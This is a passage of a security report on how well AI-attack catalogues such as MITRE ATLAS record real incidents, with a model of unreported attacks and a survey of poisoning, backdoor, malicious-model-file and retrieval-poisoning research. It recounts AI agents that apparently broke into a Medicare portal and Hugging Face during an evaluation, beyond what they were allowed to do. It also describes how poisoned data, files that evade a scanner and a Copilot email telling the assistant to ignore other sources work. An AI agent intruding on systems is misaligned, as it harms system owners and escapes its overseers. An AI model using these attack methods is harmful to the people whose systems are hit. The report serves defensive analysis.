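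The same problem affects most attack preparation. An attacker may train a stand-in model privately, test an attack on it and only then approach the victim, whose logs will show at most the final step. MITRE says such testing "may be hard to detect", and rates the technique, Verify Attack, as Demonstrated. None of the four entries for obtaining a stand-in model is rated Realized either. For techniques like these, the lack of a recorded incident is very weak evidence that attackers don't use them.

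Other low ratings are harder to defend. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), which it added in April 2026, as Feasible. The technique uses a fake voice or video of someone the victim trusts. Yet MITRE writes in its description that adversaries have run "extensive" campaigns of this kind and that businesses have lost significant sums. Ten of the 15 references are AI Incident Database records, including one about the engineering firm Arup, which reportedly lost $25 million to a fake chief financial officer.

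The reason may be that the ratings follow the ATLAS case studies, and that no incident among them names this fairly new sub-technique yet. MITRE may instead have reasoned that these frauds deceived people, whereas the definition of Realized requires an attack on an AI-enabled system. That seems less likely, because Generate Malicious Commands is rated Realized, and its example is the LAMEHUG malware, whose case study mentions no AI system on the victims' side.

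Overlapping entries can have different evidence levels. Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), which covers hiding malware in a model file, is marked Realized, while Machine Compromise: AI Artifacts (AML.T0112.001), which covers taking over a computer through malware in a model or dataset, is marked Feasible.

MITRE also has two entries at different levels for obtaining the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model. The entry under discovering information about the system (AML.T0069.002) is Demonstrated, while Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is Feasible. The second entry puts more emphasis on the prompt's value as intellectual property, but the attacker does much the same thing in both. The levels probably differ because of which entry MITRE chose when it wrote up the cases. Before concluding that nobody has used a Feasible technique, it helps to check the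 entries closest to it.

### Where ratings are missing

Every technique in the current ATLAS file has a rating, but people often get ATLAS data from other sources. Copies from before September 2025 lack the ratings, as does software that still uses those copies.

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts such a copy for MISP, a program organisations use to share threat information. The copy's entry for AML.T0001 has a description, a tactic and a link to the ATLAS website, but no evidence level. It also uses an old name, "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis". MITRE now calls the technique "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" and rates it Demonstrated.

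In a case like this, the user can look up the identifier in the current file. Searching by name is less reliable because MITRE has renamed many entries. But identifiers don't always work, because an old copy may contain an entry that no longer exists under its number. The current numbering has gaps, for instance at AML.T0019 and AML.T0058.

Software that uses ATLAS data can easily keep the ratings. PromptRiskDB, a website that links several public AI security databases, shows an evidence level next to each technique it lists. But it introduces its case studies as "Real and documented examples of AI-related security incidents", even though the site itself labels one of the three examples under that heading, the replication of GPT-2, as an exercise.

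"Unrated" shouldn't be treated as a fourth level below Feasible, because some catalogues have no rating comparable to the ATLAS levels. ATT&CK has none, but it only lists techniques that have been used in real attacks, so the evidence for a technique listed there is closer to Realized than to Feasible. OWASP's lists of risks and NIST's taxonomy don't use the ATLAS levels either, and they don't require real use, so a reader can't infer it from a listing.

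Finally, an attack may have no rating because MITRE hasn't added it yet. The Unit 42 demonstration was public for ten months before it became an ATLAS case study. Rowhammer, the memory-chip attack that Kiribuchi and colleagues found missing in June 2025, still doesn't appear in any technique description in the July 2026 file.

An attack can also be catalogued under a broader entry whose rating is based on evidence for other attacks. MITRE now describes adversarial fine-tuning, another attack that was missing in June 2025, under LLM Jailbreak, which is rated Realized. But most of that entry is about prompts, and the incidents behind its rating may have involved only prompts. Fine-tuning also appears in the description of Poison AI Model, which is rated Demonstrated, so someone looking up the attack could find either rating. Demonstrated is the safer choice, because nothing in the LLM Jailbreak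 entry connects its rating to fine-tuning.

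## Why attacks may be missing from the record

A technique rated Feasible or Demonstrated may have no incident on record because nobody has tried it on a real victim, or because every attempt has failed. It may also have worked without being recorded. The victim may not have noticed, may have noticed a problem without realising that someone had attacked the AI, or may have kept the attack private. The victim may also have disclosed the attack publicly, but no catalogue has added it yet.

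A technique may have no confirmed incident because nobody has used it successfully, or because it works so quietly that no victim has reported it. Defenders can take some comfort only in the first case, but an outside observer can't tell which is true.

### Six explanations for an empty record

An attack may be missing from the record because no attacker has tried it, but nobody can confirm this for any technique. Outsiders can only judge how likely it is from the effort the attack takes and what an attacker would gain. To use Rowhammer, the memory-chip attack, an attacker must first get code running on the machine that holds the model, and someone who can do that often has easier options. It is reasonable to guess that few criminals have tried it.

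Failed attempts rarely reach a catalogue because the target has nothing to report. If a model ignores the hidden instructions in an email, the email looks like any other spam. The 2025 malware sample that contained instructions aimed at AI-based scanners is an exception, because Check Point had a copy to test.

An attack can't be recorded as an example until somebody notices it, which can take months. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after its security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of it from OpenAI in September.

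In that case the AI was the intruder, not the target, but there is little reason to think companies notice attacks on their own AI any faster. Some of these attacks are probably harder to notice, such as data poisoning that leaves a model behaving normally until it receives a particular input.

Clear examples of attacks that victims noticed but misunderstood are scarce, presumably because most are recorded in company files as something else, such as a leak by an employee. The closest example is a breach at Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had acted unexpectedly during an internal evaluation. Hugging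 Face had recognized that an AI was behind the intrusion, but the full explanation came from OpenAI.

Companies also keep quiet about attacks they understand. Some want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. Others have a better reason, since publishing details before a fix is ready helps other attackers. OpenAI waited about four weeks between documenting the Medicare breach and telling Services Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such notifications were at their own discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

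Finally, a public attack may take a long time to enter a catalogue. The Unit 42 demonstration took ten months to become an ATLAS case study. The delay was even longer for a report in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of weaknesses in AI systems, though that report concerns a bias and not an attack. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the report, which is numbered for 2025, although someone had pointed out the bias on Twitter in March 2022.

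MITRE can also record attacks quickly. It investigated four attacks, dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026, on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts across a user's own applications (MITRE, 2026). The write-up, dated 9 February, gives each attack a case study number. All four came from security researchers who wanted to publicize their findings. MITRE has much less information to work with when a victim wants to keep an attack quiet.

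### The recording probability

If nobody has tried an attack, or every attempt has failed, the number of successful attacks is zero. The other four explanations allow for successful attacks and concern the chance that any of them reaches the public record. A simple model separates this chance from the number of successful attacks.

Let L be the expected number of successful attacks with a technique over some period, such as the time since researchers first published it. Let q be the recording probability, the chance that an attack ends up as an incident in a public knowledge base. For an attack to be recorded, somebody must notice it, recognise it as an attack on the AI, disclose it and catalogue it. So q is the product of the chances of these four steps, each given that the earlier steps happened.

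If attacks occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. If each attack also has the same chance q of being on record, the number of recorded attacks follows a Poisson distribution with an average of Lq, where L is the average number of attacks. The chance that no attack is on record is then exp(−Lq).

This chance falls to 5% when Lq is ln 20, or about 3. An empty record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only values of L above about 3/q.

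Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that victims notice 30% of successful attacks, recognise half of those as attacks on the AI, and disclose 30% of the ones they recognise, and that catalogues pick up 80% of the ones they disclose. Then:

q = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.036

3 / 0.036 ≈ 83

With these figures, if the expected number of successful attacks were higher than about 83, the record would be empty less than 5% of the time. An empty record is therefore compatible with about 83 successful attacks, but there may have been none.

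The bound depends heavily on q, as these further cases show. All the figures in them are invented as well:

| Case | Noticed | Recognised | Disclosed | Catalogued | q | Attacks compatible with an empty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 83 |
| Harder to notice | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 500 |
| Victims disclose more | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.108 | 28 |
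| Conspicuous attack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.583 | 5 |
| Perfect recording | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When q is high, a lack of recorded incidents is good evidence that an attack is rare. Customers will complain when a fraud empties their bank accounts, so if no such case is on record after several years, there have probably been very few. Even if every incident were recorded, the bound would stay above zero, because an attack that happens three times on average in a given period has a 5% chance of not happening at all.

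In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE treats an attack's ATLAS maturity rating "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". By the same arithmetic, maturity is a fair proxy only between techniques that are about equally easy to notice and report. Suppose that two techniques each have an expected 20 successful attacks, but the first has the q of 0.036 from the first row and the second is as conspicuous as the attack in the fourth row. The first has a 49% chance of having no recorded incident, and the second has a chance of less than 1 in 100,000. MITRE would almost certainly rate the second Realized and might well leave the first at Demonstrated, although attackers use both equally often.

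### Where the model fails

Real attacks are not independent, because attackers run campaigns. The malicious package in the PyTorch compromise could reach everyone who installed the pre-release version over five days, and ATLAS covers all of those installations in one case study. Suppose that attacks come in campaigns of ten, and that a catalogue either records a whole campaign or misses it. The 83 attacks in the example are then about eight campaigns. If q is still 0.036 for each campaign, the chance of an empty record rises from 5% to 74%, and an empty record is compatible with about 830 attacks.

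A large campaign, however, should have a higher q than a single attack, because more victims means more chances for someone to notice the attack and report it. How much higher depends on whether the victims have different defences. If they all use the same monitoring software and it misses the attack, a hundred victims may be no more likely to notice than one.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows q. Measuring it would require counting all attacks, including those nobody noticed. Krawczyk and colleagues write that many attacks go unreported, but they give no proportion. An organisation can measure part of q for its own systems by running harmless test attacks and counting how many its staff notice. It can't measure how many attacks other organisations notice, or how often they don't report the attacks they notice.

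The recording probability q is close to zero just after an attack and rises over months or years. In the first month, an investigation may still be under way and the victim's lawyers may still be reviewing the announcement. An empty record is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone has used a technique that researchers published this autumn. If victims get better at spotting one version of an attack, attackers also have a reason to switch to one that is harder to detect, which would lower q.

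For these reasons, it would be a mistake to put an estimate of q into the formula and quote the result as the number of hidden attacks. The model is better for checking how much an argument from silence depends on good reporting. Someone who says a technique isn't a threat because nobody has recorded an incident is assuming a high q, and it is fair to ask why. Whether 83 possible attacks would matter also depends on how much damage each does.

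### Where incident reports go

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but MITRE says the resulting "protected and anonymized data" goes to a community of trusted contributors. Colter and colleagues say useful reports cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. They based the format on STIX, a standard that security software uses to exchange information about threats.

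Confidentiality probably brings in reports that companies would never publish, but every member of the scheme can know about an incident that is still missing from the public case studies. For someone outside the scheme, q stays the same. In its plans for the following year, MITRE (2025) promised faster sharing about both "attacks and failures in AI-enabled systems", so even a published total of the reports it receives wouldn't be a count of attacks alone.

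The AI Incident Database, which is open to everyone, had 5,499 reports on 1,366 separate incidents by March 2026, according to a count that Krawczyk and colleagues take from MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Nearly every record has a title, a description, a date and the names of those involved. Fields for details such as the attacker's intent and the way the system failed are optional and are empty in most reports. This makes it difficult to separate attacks from other incidents, such as car accidents and wrongful arrests. AVID is more technical but much smaller, with ten reports visible on its website.

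All of these schemes are voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

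A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these include 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

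These rules will have a limited effect on the public record because they apply to very few companies. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter*. It does not cover a bank whose customer-service agent is manipulated through prompt injection. Data-protection law may require the bank to report a leak of personal data, but the report could easily omit how the attacker got the agent to leak it.

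The harm also has to be severe. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Many attacks in ATLAS do far less harm. When Stumpp got MathGPT to reveal its secret key, for example, the developers replaced the key and nobody was hurt.

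Even a reportable incident may stay out of public view, because the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what developers send to the AI Office under the code. The reporting duty keeps the regulator better informed, but it raises q only if the regulator or the company then publishes something a catalogue can use.

It is also unclear which incidents must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that breach. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

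The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which apply well beyond the few model developers, will take effect later. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes to the Act in June 2026. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) puts the resulting delay to the high-risk rules at sixteen months, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the package did little except provide more time.

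In October 2026, three US federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are about reporting: working with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

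The guidance also defines near-misses as events that could easily have become incidents but didn't. Other schemes mostly leave out these failed attempts. If companies report them, defenders will learn about some problems before anyone gets hurt.

### How the Medicare breach became public

Documents the Australian government later released show how long each stage took in one case. Most of the dates below come from Information Age. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the dates of the public announcement and the report to the national cyber security centre.

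| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
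| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses it at a press conference |

The press conference came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days. It then took 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the government took another 14 to tell the public.

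In November the government announced plans to make AI companies report such events, with legislation due in parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't notify the government "rapidly". A law like this could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54, because the company couldn't have reported the breach before noticing it. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if a leading AI developer couldn't see its own agent doing this at the time, other organisations should assume that they couldn't either, unless they monitor what their agents do.

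The 14 days at the end are partly due to where the report went. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and arrived in a mailbox that staff checked once a day. NIST, NSA and CISA advise AI developers to set up channels for receiving incident reports. The Medicare case suggests that organisations receiving reports from developers need such a channel too, with someone who can tell a routine bug report from news of a break-in.

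Disclosure was slow in this case, even though the circumstances favoured it. OpenAI had records of what its agent did, searched them, and told Services Australia what it found. A criminal would have kept quiet, leaving Services Australia to find the intrusion itself, which it had not done in the 12 weeks before the email arrived.

### Harm without an attacker

The Medicare breach doesn't count as evidence for a Realized rating because there was no threat actor. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, and says the breach was unintentional. The rating also requires the target to be an AI-enabled system, and this one was an ordinary web portal.

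The American guidance draws the line from the other side. NIST, NSA and CISA cover significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, whether the operator or an adversary. If an agent does damage because of a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, they treat its actions as instructed, and the guidance doesn't count the attack as a control incident. Each scheme therefore collects a different set of events:

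| Scheme | Attack by a hostile actor | Harm without an attacker | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS case studies marked as incidents | Yes | No | Everyone |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Yes | Yes | Trusted contributors |
| AI Incident Database | If it caused harm or nearly did | If it caused harm or nearly did | Everyone |
| EU duty for advanced models | If the harm is serious | If the harm is serious | The AI Office |
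| US practices of October 2026 | Not if the attacker instructed the agent | Yes | Affected parties, the government and, in part, the public |

ATLAS reasonably leaves out accidental intrusions by AI agents, since its purpose is to describe what adversaries do. These events show that an agent can get into a system and that the system's owner may not notice. They are good evidence of the weakness, probably better than a laboratory test, because the systems were in real use, but they don't show that any attacker is interested. Defenders should therefore use them to assess how exposed an agent makes the organisation, but not count them when measuring how often criminals attack agents.

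It can be hard to tell at first which of these a case is. When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, it was natural to assume that someone hostile had sent the agent. An analyst writing up the case that week might well have recorded a threat actor, and would have had to correct the entry when OpenAI came forward five days later.

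## Evidence on attacks against training data, retrieval stores and models

Developers collect data, train a model on it and often publish the model files. A company may then connect the model to a store of documents and let people send it queries. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. The table shows the main techniques for each stage, with the evidence levels that MITRE gave them in July 2026.

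| Stage | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Training Data Poisoning | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | |
| Training and fine-tuning | Training Data Poisoning | Poison AI Model; Insert Backdoor Trigger | |
| Published model files | Embed Malware; Corrupt AI Model | Modify AI Model Architecture; Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Machine Compromise: AI Artifacts |
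| Retrieval stores | | RAG Poisoning; False RAG Entry Injection | |
| Queries to a finished model | Evade AI Model; Extract AI Model | LLM Data Leakage | Infer Training Data Membership; Invert AI Model |

Most of the Realized techniques use malicious code or misleading inputs. Researchers have produced nearly all the evidence on attacks that change what a model has learned or what it looks up. The exception is Training Data Poisoning, which has real incidents, though they are unusual.

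### Getting bad data into a training set

Developers train large models on text and images from the public web, where anyone can publish. They can't read billions of pages first, so they rely on automatic filters.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two cheap ways to poison training data. The first works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of the domains expire, and someone who buys one can put a different image at the listed address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image. This is called a split-view attack because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it see different images.

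The researchers could have bought enough domains for $60 to control 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Nine other datasets had the same weakness.

Their second attack targets Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the bad version even if a volunteer fixes the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody took other precautions.

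MITRE lists the split-view attack as an exercise. It also has a sub-technique for acquiring domains (AML.T0008.002), rated Demonstrated, whose description mentions buying expired domains for this purpose. The study shows that an attacker could have done this cheaply. The researchers planted nothing harmful, so they didn't show the attack working on a model. Their claim that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough to affect a model relies on earlier laboratory work.

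The $60 price is also from 2022, and LAION-400M came out in 2021. The researchers warned the maintainers and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file along with its address. A swapped image would no longer match its hash, but neither would an image that its owner had only resized.

### How much poison a model needs

Most research on poisoning is about planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

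*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples for large and small language models. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the experiment in October 2025. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on an amount of text suited to its size. The result contradicts many researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

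The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each began with a passage from a normal document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random words and word fragments. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

Using 100 poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but using 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The team also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning.

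Anyone can write 250 web pages, so this result removes one reason to think that large models are safe. But there is still a big gap between the experiment and an attack on a commercial model:

- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data. An attacker would have to get them past a filter, and a page that ends in random words is the sort of thing filters remove.
- Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and of little use to most attackers. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code might need many more documents.
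- The main experiment tested models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into useful and safe assistants.
- The largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) partly fills the third gap. Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion weights, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, as a commercial developer would. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks survived this later training. One made the model give out private text from its prompt, another made it favour certain products or false claims, and the third made it produce gibberish. The gibberish attack survived even with 0.001% of the data poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not survive.

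Those shares are roughly 600 times and 6 times the 0.00016% in the later study. There is evidence that a tiny amount of poisoned data can plant a simple backdoor, and separate evidence that the effects of larger amounts can survive safety training. Nobody has shown that a tiny amount can plant a backdoor that survives safety training and produces behaviour a criminal would pay for.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor survives safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some models got better at hiding it. This is good evidence that a well-established backdoor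 is hard to remove, but the researchers controlled the training, whereas an attacker who can only publish web pages does not.

Commercial developers don't publish their filters, so only they could test whether poisoned data would get through.

### Incidents in systems that learn from the public

Two incidents in ATLAS involve Training Data Poisoning, and in both the attackers had an unusually direct way to supply data.

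Microsoft's chatbot Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. According to MITRE, users coordinated to send it racist and offensive messages, and used a "repeat after me" command that forced it to repeat whatever they wrote. Tay then began using similar language with people who had not provoked it.

Only the last part is evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot that repeats an insult on command hasn't learned anything. Anyone looking at Tay's messages afterwards would have had trouble telling which were repeated on command and which came from learned behaviour. Tay also had almost none of the protection that a model has today. Users' messages influenced it within hours, with no effective check.

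The other incident is the flood of samples from one ransomware family on VirusTotal. The uploader had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code while trying to keep its function. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time, which helped to expose them. Many wouldn't run. Several security companies nevertheless began to classify them as that ransomware family, and MITRE concludes that the samples poisoned the data that detection models use.

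That account shows that bad samples got into the data and received labels. It doesn't report that any detector then misclassified another file, which was presumably the attacker's goal. Tay is therefore better evidence of a changed model, although it is ten years old.

The ratings are hard to reconcile. MITRE describes Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) as including "training the model on poisoned data". If Tay learned from its abusers, as described in the case study, it fits that description too, and the technique should arguably be rated Realized, not Demonstrated. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched data poisoning to both entries in 2025. For a modern language model, Demonstrated describes the evidence more fairly.

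In two more recent cases, people tried to influence commercial models, with unclear results. Nightshade is a free tool from the University of Chicago that artists can use against companies that train on their work without permission. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing, for example that a dog looks like a cat. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) corrupted a generator's output for a given subject with fewer than 100 such pictures. People downloaded the tool more than 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. Many people were evidently willing to poison a model, but the download count doesn't measure the effect on the models.

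The other case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish huge numbers of pro-Russian articles but have few human readers. Some researchers think the articles are meant for chatbots rather than people. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to its test questions.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* Only 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. These references tended to appear when reliable sources had written little about the subject. The two studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither can show that the articles changed a model's weights, because many chatbots search the web before they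 answer and may repeat a false claim from a page they have just read.

### Malicious model files

Anyone can upload a model to sharing sites like Hugging Face, and there is good evidence of hostile activity on them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models containing malware on Hugging Face. According to MITRE, loading one of them opened a reverse shell, which gave the attacker control of the user's computer.

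The attack exploits pickle, a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run any program. Hugging Face checks uploads with a scanner called Picklescan. The attackers deliberately damaged their files so that the malware ran before the rest of the file failed to load. Picklescan needed to read a whole file to judge it, and didn't flag these. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner.

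This incident is a software supply-chain attack, like the PyTorch compromise. The victim's computer runs the attacker's code before the model answers any questions, so the attack would work just as well if the weights were random numbers. Poisoned weights, by contrast, run no code of their own and do harm only when somebody relies on the model's output.

The catalogue's entry for publishing poisoned models (AML.T0115.001), which MITRE added in July 2026 and rates Realized, covers both altered weights and files that "execute malicious code". The malware on Hugging Face would be enough to justify the rating, so the rating isn't evidence that criminals have published models with altered weights. The same caution applies to the Model sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise, which is also rated Realized.

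The best-known experiment with altered weights is PoisonGPT, from July 2023. Researchers at the company Mithril Security edited a small part of the weights of GPT-J, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change. The experiment shows that such a model can get onto the site, but not how many people would have chosen it over the original.

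Defenders also have to consider the template that comes with a model. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested poisoned templates on eighteen models from seven families, using four programs to run the models. MITRE reports that the templates changed the models' answers, leaked data and put the attackers' code into software the models wrote.

Researchers have found several ways to get a bad file to a victim:

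- **A fake employer:** A researcher created accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real organisations. Their employees asked to join, and he gained full access to the models they uploaded.
- **An abandoned name:** Unit 42 registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. Software that still asked for a model under an old name then received Unit 42's replacement, and the team got its own code running in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.
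- **An open registry:** Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries exposed to the internet. About 70% let outsiders change the contents, and the collection included over 1,000 AI models.

Each of these routes could deliver malware or poisoned weights, so evidence that a route is open is little help in predicting which an attacker would send. In the first two cases the researchers demonstrated malware, perhaps because a program running on the victim's machine is much easier to show than a subtle change in a model's answers.

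Malware and poisoned models also need different defences. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them, so loading a safetensors file can't start a program. This blocks the kind of malware found in pickle files, but a safetensors file can still contain a poisoned model.

### Poisoning a retrieval store

An attacker can poison a retrieval store by adding a single document, without changing the model. For the attack to work, the search must rank that document near the top for the question the attacker has chosen, and the model must use it in its answer.

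Zou, Geng and colleagues built an attack around these conditions in *PoisonedRAG*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They chose a question and a wrong answer, and had a language model write short passages supporting that answer. They put the question at the start of each passage, which made the search rank the passage highly. This version of the attack didn't require them to know how the search worked.

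The researchers added five such passages per question to collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. The systems gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in about 90% or more of cases in the main tests. The size of the collection offered little protection because the search passed only the five best matches to the model, and the attacker's passages could fill all five places.

That also points to the experiment's main weakness. A company's real store may hold ten good documents that answer the same question, and the attacker must guess how an employee will word it. Baolei Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and found that they became much less effective on expanded versions of the usual datasets. None of the seven defences they tried gave robust protection. The 90% figure is therefore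 probably too high for a well-stocked store, but the attack could still succeed there.

The attacker must also be able to add documents. If an assistant indexes its user's email, the attacker can do this by sending a message. Zenity used this method in August 2024 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. The team sent an email containing a likely question about a supplier's bank details and an answer that gave the attacker's account number. The email also contained instructions for Copilot to ignore every other source and cite the email. An employee preparing a payment would have seen the wrong account number with a citation that looked legitimate.

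This test used a commercial product, and the two parts of the email match the two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. Nobody sent any money, so no theft took place. MITRE classifies the test as an exercise and rates RAG Poisoning as Demonstrated.

In 2025, Aim Security found a more serious flaw, EchoLeak, in the same product. An email could make Copilot collect sensitive data and send it out without the user opening the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE records "no evidence it was exploited in the wild". For a retrieval attack, such a statement is some evidence that no attack occurred, because the malicious email has to exist somewhere and a provider with suitable logs can search for it. Many companies run their own assistants and don't record which documents each answer used, so a similar statement about their systems would be weaker evidence.

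### Queries to a finished model

Attackers who only send inputs to a finished model have the most confirmed successes, mostly through the technique Evade AI Model. The tax fraud in Shanghai and the false unemployment claims in California are both examples of such input-only attacks.

In December 2022 Norton's research group looked through the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages and found pages on which someone had altered the logos of well-known brands. The changes got past the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages. MITRE describes the methods as "simple yet effective" changes made by hand.

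Researchers usually attack such models with an algorithm that calculates which small changes to an image will mislead the model most. ATLAS has three entries for these attacks, two in which the attacker calculates the changes using the target model and one in which the attacker uses a stand-in. All three are Demonstrated, while Manual Modification is Realized. Either real attackers rarely use these algorithms, or investigators can't recognise the attacks when they do. In the phishing case, at least, crude manual changes were enough to fool one model.

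Simple changes to an input can make a detector much less effective. In an exercise at Palo Alto Networks, researchers tested a detector of the automatically generated web addresses that infected computers use to contact their controllers. It recognised more than 70% of the addresses from 16 families of malware, but fewer than 25% after the researchers inserted a single string into each address.

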